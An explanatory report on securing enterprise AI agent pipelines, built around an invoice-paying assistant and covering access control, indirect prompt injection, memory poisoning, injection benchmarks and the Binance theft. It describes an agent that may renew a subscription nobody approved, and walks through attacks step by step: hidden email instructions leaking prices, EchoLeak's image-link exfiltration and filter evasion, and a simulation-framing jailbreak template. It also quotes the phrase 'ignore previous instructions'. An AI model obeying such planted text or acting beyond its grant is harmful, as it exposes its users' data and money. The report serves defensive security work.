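# Securing AI orchestration pipelines and model access in enterprises

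## What is an AI orchestration pipeline, and what can it reach?

An AI orchestration pipeline is the chain of language models, tools and data sources that carries out a task for an organisation, such as paying an invoice or fixing a bug. A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it can draft a payment order but cannot send one. Companies therefore connect the model to their mail, databases, code and payment systems and run it in a loop. The model receives a task, names an action, receives the result and names the next action, until the task is done. A model run this way is called an agent. These connections make the agent useful, but it needs securing because it could misuse any of them, either by mistake or because somebody has misled it.

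The harness is the software that connects the model to everything else. It gives the model instructions and a list of tools, carries out the actions the model requests, and returns the results. The model requests each action with a tool call, which names a function to run and the arguments to give it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats the tool call as the point where security has to be decided, because that is when a plan in the model's text becomes an effect outside it. The paper includes read-only calls, since reading a confidential file also needs permission. In larger pipelines, a component called the orchestrator plans the task, calls tools and assigns parts of the work to other agents.

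Many companies make these connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that spares developers from writing a separate connector for every pairing of agent and service. The application that runs the agent, called the host, contains one or more clients, which exchange messages with the servers that expose tools and data (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026). A tool call is a short message containing the tool's name and arguments. According to the maintainers' announcement of the 28 July version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the name now also appears in the message's headers, where a gateway between agent and server can read it and allow or refuse the call. The arguments stay in the body, so a gateway that reads only the name can detect a call to a payment tool but not the recipient or the amount.

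The maintainers of the main MCP development kits count close to half a billion downloads a month. Automated builds inflate download counts, so the number of available tools is a better sign of what agents can now reach. Surapani and colleagues cite a study of public MCP repositories that found 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which were built to take action.

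### One invoice, step by step

Take a manufacturer that uses an assistant to handle its suppliers' invoices. The company runs the harness on its own servers and rents the model from a provider. The pipeline has these parts:

| Component | What it does | Credential | What the credential opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator and its harness | Plans the task, calls tools, hands out work | An identity for the running program, and a task token that names the clerk and the job | No company data directly; the harness exchanges the task token for the narrower tokens below |
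| Model service | Produces the next tool call or answer | A token for the provider's service | The model only |
| Retrieval | Finds passages in mail and contracts and places them in the model's input | A read token | The invoice mailbox and the contract archive |
| Vendor database | Holds suppliers' bank accounts and purchase orders | A read token | Vendor records |
| Payment tool | Submits bank transfers | A payment token | Transfers of up to €10,000 each, to accounts in the vendor database |
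| Contract checker (an agent) | Compares an invoice with the supplier's contract | Its own identity and a read token | One supplier's contract |

A clerk in accounts payable signs in through the company's single sign-on and types a request to process the day's approved invoices. The harness creates the task token and passes the request to the orchestrator's model with standing instructions and the list of tools. The model's first tool call searches the mailbox. Retrieval returns an email from a packaging supplier with an invoice for €8,400, and the text of both enters the model's input. The orchestrator then looks up the supplier in the vendor database and finds a purchase order for the same amount and a bank account on file.

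The price still needs checking, so the orchestrator calls the contract checker to find out whether the contract allows it. The checker fetches the contract with its own token, reads it and returns two sentences: the price matches the contract, and payment is due within 30 days. The orchestrator then calls the payment tool with the supplier's number, the invoice number and the amount. The payment service checks the limit and the account, makes the transfer and returns a confirmation, which the assistant reports to the clerk.

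The credentials in this example follow the pattern in OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for heads of security. A task token links the job to the person who started it and the program that runs it. The harness exchanges this token for short-lived credentials, each limited to one resource and one kind of action. To save time, a company could instead give the harness a single long-lived password to all four systems. The invoice would still go through, so a successful run is little evidence that the arrangement is safe.

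### Who chooses the next step

The developer of ordinary invoice software fixes the order of steps in advance: match the invoice to a purchase order, compare the amounts, then pay or stop. Barring a bug, an email can change the values that pass through those steps but cannot add a step. According to Zhou and Zhang (2026) in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, the main difference between conventional distributed systems and agents is how their control flow is determined. Conventional systems have call graphs (maps of which component calls which) fixed in code, and they keep control logic separate from untrusted data. An agent's control flow develops during the run from natural-language text that contains both instructions and outside observations.

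Suppose the packaging supplier's email lists a different bank account from the one on file. The orchestrator might search older mail for an explanation, ask the contract checker, or stop and ask the clerk. The model chooses among these steps itself, without branches written by a developer, after reading its whole input, where the clerk's request and the supplier's email are both just text. The company bought the assistant for this flexibility, but it also lets a sentence in an email affect what happens next. An outsider can exploit that by hiding instructions in an email, an attack called indirect prompt injection.

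An agent can take an unauthorised action even when there is no attacker. OpenAI compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent would handle the same invoice work when a document-signing subscription that the process depends on is about to lapse. The employee recognises that renewal is a new commitment and refers it to someone more senior. Conventional software stops because renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewal would help complete the task and try to pay. If the vendor is on the approved list and the sum is below the limit, every component may permit the payment even though nobody at the company has agreed to the contract. Real employees, unlike the one in OpenAI's example, sometimes approve things they should not, which is why companies set approval rules for staff. But a spending limit does not solve the agent's problem, because the payment service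 receives only a vendor and an amount, which do not show whether renewing the subscription is part of what the clerk requested.

Zhou and Zhang add that the clerk has to grant authority before the plan exists, so the permissions must let the assistant discover what it needs while limiting what it does afterwards. Conditions can also change while work is under way, and checking only the call that started the work would miss the resulting problems. If the clerk withdraws a request after the orchestrator has queued a transfer, the transfer may still go ahead. If the bank's confirmation gets lost, a retry may pay the supplier twice.

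### The terms of access control

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorization determines whether that request is allowed. When the payment service verifies that a token belongs to the invoice assistant, it authenticates the assistant. The subscription renewal would pass that check but fail authorization, because the clerk asked for something else.

A principal is a person, agent or service in whose name an action takes place. Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals of an agent system in five layers, which fit the invoice assistant as follows:

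- the human user, here the clerk;
- the operator, here the manufacturer, which configures the assistant and sets its policies;
- the orchestrator;
- the sub-agents, here the contract checker;
- the tool endpoints, meaning the mailbox, the contract archive, the vendor database and the payment service.

Authority should start with the clerk and narrow as it passes down. But the endpoints also send content back up. The assistant needs permission to read an inbox, for example, and strangers can leave text for it there. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep one map of who passed authority to whom and another of where each piece of content came from, and argue that a decision about a tool call needs both. For a transfer, the map of authority would show that the clerk may pay this supplier, but only the map of content would show that the account number came from an email and not from the vendor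 database.

Zhou and Zhang distinguish several things that people commonly call "permission". Authority is everything a principal can access and every effect it can produce. The clerk's authority may cover the whole supplier list. A grant is the part of that authority that the clerk delegates for one task under stated conditions, in this case paying today's approved invoices. An approval is an explicit confirmation from a user or a designated reviewer, such as the finance manager's consent to a renewal. The presence of a payment tool in the assistant's list is none of these, because it shows that the assistant is able to call the tool but not whether it is allowed to.

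Least privilege is the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs. The assistant needs to look up bank accounts but not edit them, so its token for the vendor database is read-only. An engineer can work out which permissions ordinary software needs by reading its code. An agent can reach the same goal through several plans that need different permissions, so the minimum depends on the plan it picks, as Zhou and Zhang point out. The contract checker can read a contract with a program on the company's own servers, which keeps the text inside the company, but if it picks a hosted document service, it also needs permission to disclose the contract to that service.

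Complete mediation means checking every access at the moment of use, rather than once at sign-in. This old principle also has to cover more when agents are involved, because a single request can cross several boundaries. Zhou and Zhang trace an assistant that drafts a report from company records, has another agent review it and sends it to an outside recipient, and they find four places that need separate decisions. The invoice assistant needs matching decisions when it reads the contract archive, delegates to the contract checker, sends text to the rented model and releases money to a supplier. Because these decisions are separate, permission to read a contract does not include permission to send it anywhere.

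A confused deputy is a program with broad permissions that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. The packaging supplier cannot log in to the payment service, but it can write to the mailbox. If its email led the assistant to pay an invoice that nobody had approved, the assistant would be using the clerk's authority for the supplier's benefit. Authentication would not prevent this, because every token would be genuine and nobody would have impersonated anyone.

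### How much harm is possible

OpenAI proposes three measures for judging how exposed a deployment is. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with all enforced controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most serious result the agent can cause before a person or a separate control has to decide whether it may go further.

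The invoice assistant's reachable surface includes the mailbox, the contract archive, the vendor database, the payment service, the suppliers' bank accounts and the model provider, which receives much of what the assistant reads. Its blast radius is smaller because the payment service rejects accounts that are not in the vendor database, and the assistant cannot edit that database. A misled assistant therefore cannot pay a stranger, but it can still pay a real supplier twice, settle a disputed bill or renew the subscription.

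The maximum completed effect is large because the payment service caps each transfer at €10,000 but doesn't cap the total. Fifty wrong transfers would come to €500,000, and the service would allow every one. If the company required the finance manager's approval before the day's payments could exceed €50,000, the assistant could lose at most €50,000 a day without that approval. The limit per transfer is the same in both versions, so a reviewer who checked only that limit would miss the difference.

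Lost money is easier to count than leaked data. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customers' files and drafts replies to them. Requiring a person to approve each outgoing message limits what the agent can send, but the agent can still read sensitive records, and their contents could leave by other permitted routes. The invoice assistant, for example, could leak data through the reference line of a bank transfer, which the recipient can read. OpenAI offers the measures as a quick aid alongside ordinary threat modelling and gives no scale for them, so they work best for comparing two versions of the same pipeline, as with the daily cap above.

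### Who runs the agent

Who must set such limits depends partly on who operates the agent. OpenAI distinguishes enterprise-managed agents from agents that a provider's platform manages. The invoice assistant, as described, is enterprise-managed. The manufacturer controls the servers, harness, credentials and access rules, while the provider runs the model and processes the text it receives.

If the manufacturer instead bought the assistant as a hosted service, the provider would operate the harness too. The provider would then be largely responsible for securing the service, keeping customers separate from one another, maintaining the infrastructure and protecting any credentials it stored. The manufacturer would still decide who may start the assistant, which mailboxes and databases it may open, how much authority it receives and when a person must approve. It would also have to confirm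 that the access it had configured matched what it intended. OpenAI's guide leaves responsibility for the outcome with whoever deployed the agent, but OpenAI sells both models and agents, so it has an interest in how responsibility is divided.

Many deployments fall between the two. A provider may run the harness remotely while the connector to the payment system stays inside the company's network. The company remains responsible for securing that connector, even when a remote agent starts the request. If the harness runs on the company's own machines but the model runs elsewhere, prompts, retrieved passages and tool results may all still travel to the provider. A harness also does not isolate the agent from the rest of the machine. The environment around it has to do that, for instance by limiting the files and network addresses that the agent's processes can reach.

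### How widely companies use agents

In the consulting firm McKinsey's 2026 survey, 40% of respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Looser questions produce higher figures. In a survey by the services company Genpact, 79% reported having agents in production, but only 20% described their use as broad and consistent across the business (EconoTimes, November, *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking*).

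Companies appear less sure how much to let agents do unsupervised. In VentureBeat's August survey, 56% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents either already let them make certain changes to live systems with only automated tests and no human review, or were preparing to within a year. The July figure was 75%, according to *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026). The 19-point drop in one month may partly reflect who answered each survey, but the lower figure is still a majority.

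## How does text in a document become an action in company systems?

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent will read. The attacker needs no account at the company and never deals with the agent directly. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types in the hostile text. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the indirect form scales far better, because one poisoned document can affect every user whose agent retrieves it.

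### From email to tool call

Suppose the packaging supplier in the invoice example wants to know what its competitors charge. It adds a paragraph to its next email, in white letters on a white background, with a request to look up the competitors' prices and copy them into the reference line of the payment. The attack then runs as follows:

1. The email reaches the invoice mailbox. It carries no malware and no suspicious link, so the spam filter lets it through.
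2. The clerk asks the assistant to process the day's invoices. Retrieval fetches the email and converts it to plain text. This removes the colours, so the hidden paragraph now looks like any other.
3. The harness places the standing instructions, the clerk's request and the email in the model's input. The model treats the paragraph as part of the job. It requests a search of the contract archive and then a payment with the prices in the reference line.
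4. The harness runs both calls with the assistant's own tokens. The archive and the payment service accept them, because the assistant may read contracts and pay this supplier.

The supplier can then read its competitors' prices on its bank statement. Every component except the model has worked exactly as its developers intended.

The attack succeeds in the third step. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) explains that many applications combine developers' instructions and other people's data in a single stretch of natural language. These applications have no reliable way to keep the two separate. Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Developers can prevent that by sending the command and the data to the database separately. But a language model has only one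 input, and any word in it can influence the output. A label such as "the following is an email from outside" makes the model less likely to obey instructions in the email, but doesn't prevent it from doing so.

Besides email, an agent may encounter hostile text in web pages, forms filled in by customers, calendar invitations and tool results. A tool result can contain an injection even if nobody has tampered with the tool, because many tools return text that outsiders wrote, such as support tickets or product reviews.

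The attack can be very reliable against an agent with no defences. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney hid an instruction in emails and fed them to a summariser without safeguards, which followed the instruction every time. The result is a worst case because Gibney, who works for Forcepoint, which sells security software, chose an unguarded target. Commercial assistants have several layers of protection, and attackers have to get past all of them.

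### What an attacker needs to steal data

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) calls the combination that makes data theft possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources, and a way to send data out. Each is ordinary on its own. A search tool for confidential contracts is fairly safe if nobody outside the company can supply text that it reads, and an agent that reads hostile web pages has little to leak if it has no access to private data.

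The invoice assistant has all three: it can read the contract archive, it receives mail from strangers, and it writes the reference line of a bank transfer. A company could prevent this theft by removing any one of them, for instance by having the payment service write the reference line instead of the assistant. The route by which data leaves is often the hardest to find, because it need not be a tool for sending anything.

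The trifecta covers only data theft. An injected instruction can make an AI system that reads untrusted text and can take actions delete files or pay a disputed invoice, even if the system has no access to secrets and no way to send data out.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their mail, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built a working attack on Copilot, named it EchoLeak, and reported it to Microsoft. The flaw became public that June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's disclosure.

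The attack began with a single email. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions, but the researchers worded theirs as an ordinary business request to the human recipient, and the classifier missed it. The email stayed in the employee's mailbox until Copilot retrieved it while answering one of the employee's questions. The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email, although the employee still had to use Copilot.

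Copilot could read whatever the employee could read, including internal files and messages. The email's hidden instructions led Copilot to pick out the most sensitive details in its input and add them to a web address. They also included a request not to mention the email, so the employee could not tell from the answer where the problem came from.

Copilot had no tool for emailing the data to the attacker, so the instructions made it include an image in its answer, with the stolen details in the image's address. A chat window loads images automatically, so displaying the answer was enough to send a request to that address. Microsoft had two protections against this. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but not those written in an alternative format. The browser also refused to load images from unapproved domains, but one approved domain belonged to a Microsoft Teams service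 that would fetch outside addresses on request. The image request therefore went to that service, which passed it on to the attacker's server.

Microsoft deployed a fix on its servers in May 2025, a month before publication, and customers had to do nothing. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. It worked on a commercial product, but Microsoft reported no sign that anyone had used it against customers.

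Microsoft 365 Copilot had similar flaws before EchoLeak and after EchoLeak was fixed. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier one, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. The attack required the victim to click that link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. *SearchLeak* (2026), published in June 2026 by the security company Varonis, describes another attack chain that could take emails, login codes and company files out of Copilot with one click.

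Stolen data can also bypass a company's own monitoring on its way out. An attack called ShadowLeak, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025, used a crafted email to make ChatGPT's research agent search a Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing the results. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and the company's security software might have recorded nothing.

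### The Copilot Studio and Agentforce flaws

In April 2026, Capsule Security disclosed injection flaws in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce, two platforms on which businesses build their own agents. In both cases, the hostile text entered through a form. The table is based on Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) and, for the companies' responses, Claw Times, a small news site.

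| | Copilot Studio | Agentforce |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A field in a SharePoint form | A public form for sales enquiries, open to anyone |
| Data at risk | Customer data within reach of the agent's connected actions | Sales leads in the customer database |
| Way out | An email to the attacker's address | An email |
| Response | Patch on 15 January 2026, after a report on 24 November 2025 | Fix for the reported scenario, and human confirmation by default for the agent's email actions |

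The EchoLeak attack relied on a gap in how a chat window loads images. Capsule's attack needed no such gap, because these agents could already send email. A filter for links and images would not have stopped it, since the data left through a tool that the company had connected on purpose. Salesforce now has a person see the message before it goes out, which suits this attack better than a filter would but helps only if the person notices something wrong.

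Both platforms had been vulnerable to similar attacks before. Brodt and colleagues list a 2025 attack on Agentforce, ForcedLeak, that entered through the same kind of sales form. The researchers behind it got the data out through an expired web domain, available for $5, that was still on Salesforce's approved list. Researchers writing for the Cloud Security Alliance found an earlier flaw in Copilot Studio, which Microsoft fixed within two months. Their tests suggested that the fix mainly made a filter recognise the text they had submitted.

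Accounts of the April flaws disagree about how well the defences worked and whether anyone exploited the flaws. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* reports that Microsoft's controls detected the data leaving but did not block it. Claw Times reports that the January patch did not fully stop the leak. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, says the flaws were exploited. Security Boulevard describes only what attackers could have done, and none of these accounts names a victim.

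### What people have planted on the open web

Real attacks may be less inventive than those researchers devise, so several groups have searched the web for injections that people have planted. In April 2026, Google reported on scans of Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. Its teams searched for phrases typical of injections, used the Gemini model to classify each match by intent and then checked the results by hand. Most of the injections were pranks, notes to AI summarisers, attempts to promote a business or attempts to keep AI crawlers away. A small number aimed to steal data or delete files, and Google judged these unsophisticated. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

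Forcepoint published the other report that month, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, in which Sewani analysed ten live examples. One gave step-by-step instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, and another steered agents to a donation link. A third contained a command to delete what looked like a backup folder, a fourth tried to obtain an API key (a password for software), and a fifth tried to send agents to a website's administration page. The rest tried to redirect visitors, promote a person, manipulate a page's summary or make the model refuse to answer.

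Sewani treats the ten as evidence of active weaponisation, which seems too strong for some of them. One is a request for a poem about corn, and another is an instruction to use the word "cows" throughout the summary. The request for an API key also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking exercise. Sewani does not document any agent that obeyed or any transfer of money.

Khodayari and colleagues report the counts that Google left out. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two search engines for internet-connected servers, and reviewed the matches with a partly automated procedure. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. In the Common Crawl part of the data, about eight pages per million were affected.

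More than half of the injections, 8,894, were meant to disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce garbage. The other purposes were protecting personal data or copyright (4,093), exposing bots (3,096), and improving somebody's reputation or sales (1,521), and some injections had more than one purpose. Within the disruptive group, 157 contained harmful commands, such as one to delete database tables. Only 13 were meant to steal data, and these mostly targeted customer-support agents, which often have access to user data and internal systems.

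The study also tested whether such text works, in 5,200 trials where 13 models summarised web pages. Models followed the embedded instructions at most 8% of the time, and the highest rates came from smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page's structure stayed intact, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. A harness that reduces an email to plain text may therefore remove clues that help the model tell content from instructions.

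All these searches probably undercount the most capable attackers. They looked for stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", but EchoLeak's email avoided them to evade filters. They also covered only public web content, while the Copilot and Agentforce attacks arrived by private email and web form.

### Attacks in several stages, and attacks that last

Brodt and colleagues studied how far attacks can go after the hostile text reaches the model. They call injected text that behaves like malware "promptware" and divide an attack into seven stages: entering the model's input, overriding its restrictions, exploring what the application can reach, persisting, receiving remote commands, spreading to other systems, and carrying out the final harm. They then classified 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026.

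The researchers report in their abstract that at least 21 attacks went through four or more stages, though their breakdown by period adds up to 22. No attack went through more than five. The share with at least four rose from none of three in 2023 to seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 in 2025 and early 2026. But the researchers picked prominent cases, many of them demonstrations, so the trend is evidence of what is possible, and only weak evidence of how often it happens. Their definitions are also broad. For example, they count EchoLeak as persistent because its email stayed in the mailbox until it was retrieved.

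A stronger kind of persistence uses the agent's memory. Some assistants save notes about a user and add them to the model's input in every later conversation. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets an instruction saved among those notes. The agent then reads it in every later conversation, whatever the user asks, even after the user deletes the original email or closes the web page.

In September 2024, researchers showed that a web page could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it leak data from later conversations. A month later, another demonstration stored an instruction to keep fetching new commands from a GitHub page, so the attacker could change the assistant's orders at any time without another injection. By January 2026, an attack called ZombieAgent had combined memory poisoning, through an email or a file, with text that copied itself to new victims.

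If the invoice assistant had such a memory, one email could plant a note that the packaging supplier's invoices need no contract check. The assistant might then overpay for months, even if no later email contained anything suspicious. OpenAI's guide recommends isolating and reviewing what an agent remembers, and ensuring that those memories cannot silently redirect a sensitive action. For example, the payment service could require proof of the contract check before paying the supplier, regardless of the assistant's notes.

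### How testers measure resistance

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, was an early standard test for agents that use tools. Testers give an agent ordinary tasks, plant hostile instructions in the data it reads, and record how often the attacks succeed and how well the agent still does its tasks. Freestone (2026), an executive at a data-security company, writes in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* that the American and British AI safety institutes both used the test. Freestone also cites AgentDojo's finding that defences which reduced successful attacks made agents considerably less useful.

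A fixed set of attacks goes out of date quickly, because developers can prepare for it and attackers move on. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point to defences that held older attacks to a 0% success rate but failed against attackers who adapted to them. They therefore ran a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, together with AI developers and the two governments' institutes. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and, in most scenarios, did not reveal it in its final answer to the user.

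The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that called tools (4.8%), as the invoice assistant does, than against agents that operated a screen (3.1%) or wrote code (2.5%).

Opus 4.5 had the best result, at 0.5%, but participants still broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. Against every model, successes kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. An attack that had worked once on a Claude or GPT model worked again at least half the time when rerun. The attacks that beat Opus 4.5 also succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model.

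Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and the exact action they had to trigger. A supplier writing to the invoice mailbox sees neither. But many clumsy attempts lower the average, and a real attacker could practise elsewhere and send only the version that works.

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, shows that the success of prompt injection depends heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. VentureBeat reported that when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the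 200th attempt was 57.1%.

If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 17.8%, ten attempts would give 86%. The measured figure was lower than that even after 200 attempts, so the attempts were not independent. Attacks succeeded easily in some situations and never in others. A company therefore learns more from testing its own pipeline repeatedly than from applying a published average.

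Newer models generally resist prompt injection better. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 reports the best result any model had achieved on an injection benchmark by the testing company Gray Swan. According to Digital Applied (2026), in coding tests with up to 200 attempts per scenario, attacks that adapted to the model's responses succeeded 0.41% of the time against Mythos 5 and 2.09% against the earlier Opus 4.8. The even older Opus 4.6 had a 0% attack success rate on coding in February, but the tests probably differed, so scores are best compared within the same test.

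### Why filters and training give no guarantee

A filter inspects text before the model reads it and blocks what resembles an attack. It can learn to recognize known attacks, but an attacker can phrase the same request in countless other ways, including in another language or in encoded text. Blocking everything that sounds like an instruction would also block the many legitimate instructions in business documents. For example, an invoice may contain an instruction to pay a particular account within 30 days, which the assistant has to use.

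Training has a similar limit. Developers show a model many injections and reward it for ignoring them, so it obeys them less often. But the model has only learned a tendency from examples, and an attacker can search for a case the examples did not cover. In the competition, one template that presented the situation as a simulation with its own control panel worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, with only small changes of wording. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between general ability, measured by a difficult science test, and resistance to attack, and concluded that a model's family and training mattered more.

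According to Brodt and colleagues, filters and training both make an attack less likely but do not prevent it. Filters also need constant updating as attackers change their methods. Some designs keep instructions and untrusted data apart to try to avoid the problem, but this makes them somewhat less flexible.

### The case that the remaining risk is manageable

The developers do not claim that they can eliminate prompt injection. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it "is not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". They argue that a company can live with an agent that is occasionally misled, as long as something outside the model limits what the agent can do. Companies already accept that some employees will fall for phishing, and they restrict what one deceived employee can do alone.

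OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent asked to fix a bug. A file in the code repository contains instructions to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. The agent may obey, but the repository's rules block both changes, and the agent can only propose code, not release it. It may waste time or suggest something harmful, but the damage does not reach customers. Even with these limits, reducing the success rate of such attacks helps, because people and systems then have fewer bad proposals to stop.

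The argument is strongest where one system controls the harmful step, such as a code release or a bank transfer. It is weaker for confidential data, which can leak through routes nobody had considered. Willison (2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could send emails to its user's own inbox without approval. The emails could contain images from outside websites, and opening an email sent a request to those sites. Microsoft's file storage can create download links that need no login, so an injected instruction could put such a link in the request and give an attacker the file. A rule requiring approval for mail to outsiders would not have stopped this, because the email went only to the user.

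## What if a component or an employee's account is taken over?

An attacker who controls a genuine part of a pipeline doesn't need prompt injection. Someone who has stolen the clerk's login can ask the invoice assistant for every supplier's prices. Training the model to ignore orders in emails doesn't help, because this request arrives through the channel the model is supposed to obey.

An attacker with the clerk's login can have the assistant do anything it is allowed to do for the clerk, within the limits the payment service enforces. An attacker who takes over the harness can bypass the model and send tool calls directly, using any token the harness holds. The payment service's limits still apply to those calls unless the attacker has also taken over the payment service.

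### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took cryptocurrency worth $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange (Moon, *Binance attackers used fake job interviews to pull off $6.3 billion crypto heist*, 2026). The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea denies this. Binance published a preliminary account on 3 November, which remains subject to further investigation and independent review, according to Makhana Mornings' *Binance incident report* (2026).

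The attack began in June with an engineer on Binance's wallet team, whom the company calls Engineer A. The engineer clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program developers use to install other software (Muncaster, 2026, *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*). Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but this could not undo what the attackers had already learned about Engineer A's work and colleagues.

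In September, someone posing as a project director contacted Engineer B through a genuine recruitment platform. A fake HR representative held the first interview and shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos to build trust. Near the end of the second interview, Engineer B was told to download a coding assignment onto a work computer. The assignment installed malware that the computer's security software missed. The malware replaced part of a real development tool with a malicious version that took commands from the attackers' server.

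On 20 October, the attackers used Engineer B's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two more computers, belonging to Engineer A and another wallet engineer, Engineer C. On Engineer A's computer, they found a token for deploying containers, which are packaged programs that a company can start on its servers. Anyone with the token could run new software on those servers. Binance had changed Engineer A's credentials in June, but that could not protect a token on the computer in October.

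Nine days later, the attackers logged in to Engineer C's computer, used Engineer A's credentials to deploy a container, and ran a script against the service that signs transactions from Binance's wallets. Starting at 20:05 UTC, they moved 233.46 million XRP out of five internet-connected wallets in four minutes, then took Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. Authentication alone could not have exposed the attackers, because the token was genuine and the computer belonged to an employee.

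Binance suspended withdrawals after an internal alert about large transfers, but this did not stop all of the theft. The attackers had used 50 signing transactions to manipulate the account, and AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that Binance had to build new procedures to revoke the authorisations. The last unauthorised transfer went out at 23:56, nearly four hours after the first. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted.

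### What the AI tool contributed

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the AI tool the only new element of the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), Segal lists the other steps as a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an over-broad deployment permission, and says, "None of it required a model." Segal argues that since 2023 most security experts have asked what hackers can do with AI models, but few have asked about the AI tools their victims already use.

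The AI tool helped the attackers get from one engineer's computer to two others, one of which held the deployment token. This happened before they took control of the wallets, although Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, writes that they used the tool "to take control of the exchange's wallets". The token would have been just as dangerous if they had reached that computer with another phishing message. A rule that a second engineer must approve every deployment to the wallet systems might have stopped the theft either way.

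The June step also involved a popular AI coding tool, which Engineer A was trying to install when the download went wrong, as Landymore (2026) reports in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*. The headline overstates the tool's role, because developers install Homebrew for all kinds of purposes and the same advertisement could have misled any of them.

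AI may have contributed less directly, through the permissions that employees and tools held. Binance's co-chief executive, Yi He, said on 28 November that the company had loosened some permissions during the year's push to adopt AI, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026). InternetUA's *Криптобіржа Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), relaying a Yahoo Finance report, adds that Yi He thought the theft might be linked to overly broad access for internal AI tools, though nobody had established the final technical cause. If the link is real, one of the failures that Segal counts as ordinary may partly result from the AI rollout.

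Binance says it has rebuilt the AI tool, its access controls and the affected wallet system, replaced the affected devices, and withdrawn engineers' credentials and tokens. Yi He announced that employees would get only the information they need for their jobs, and that company devices would get sandboxes, closed-off environments for running software safely. Basis Desk's *Binance Hires Mandiant and SlowMist for Security Audits* (2026), an AI-generated article, names the outside reviewers as Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains.

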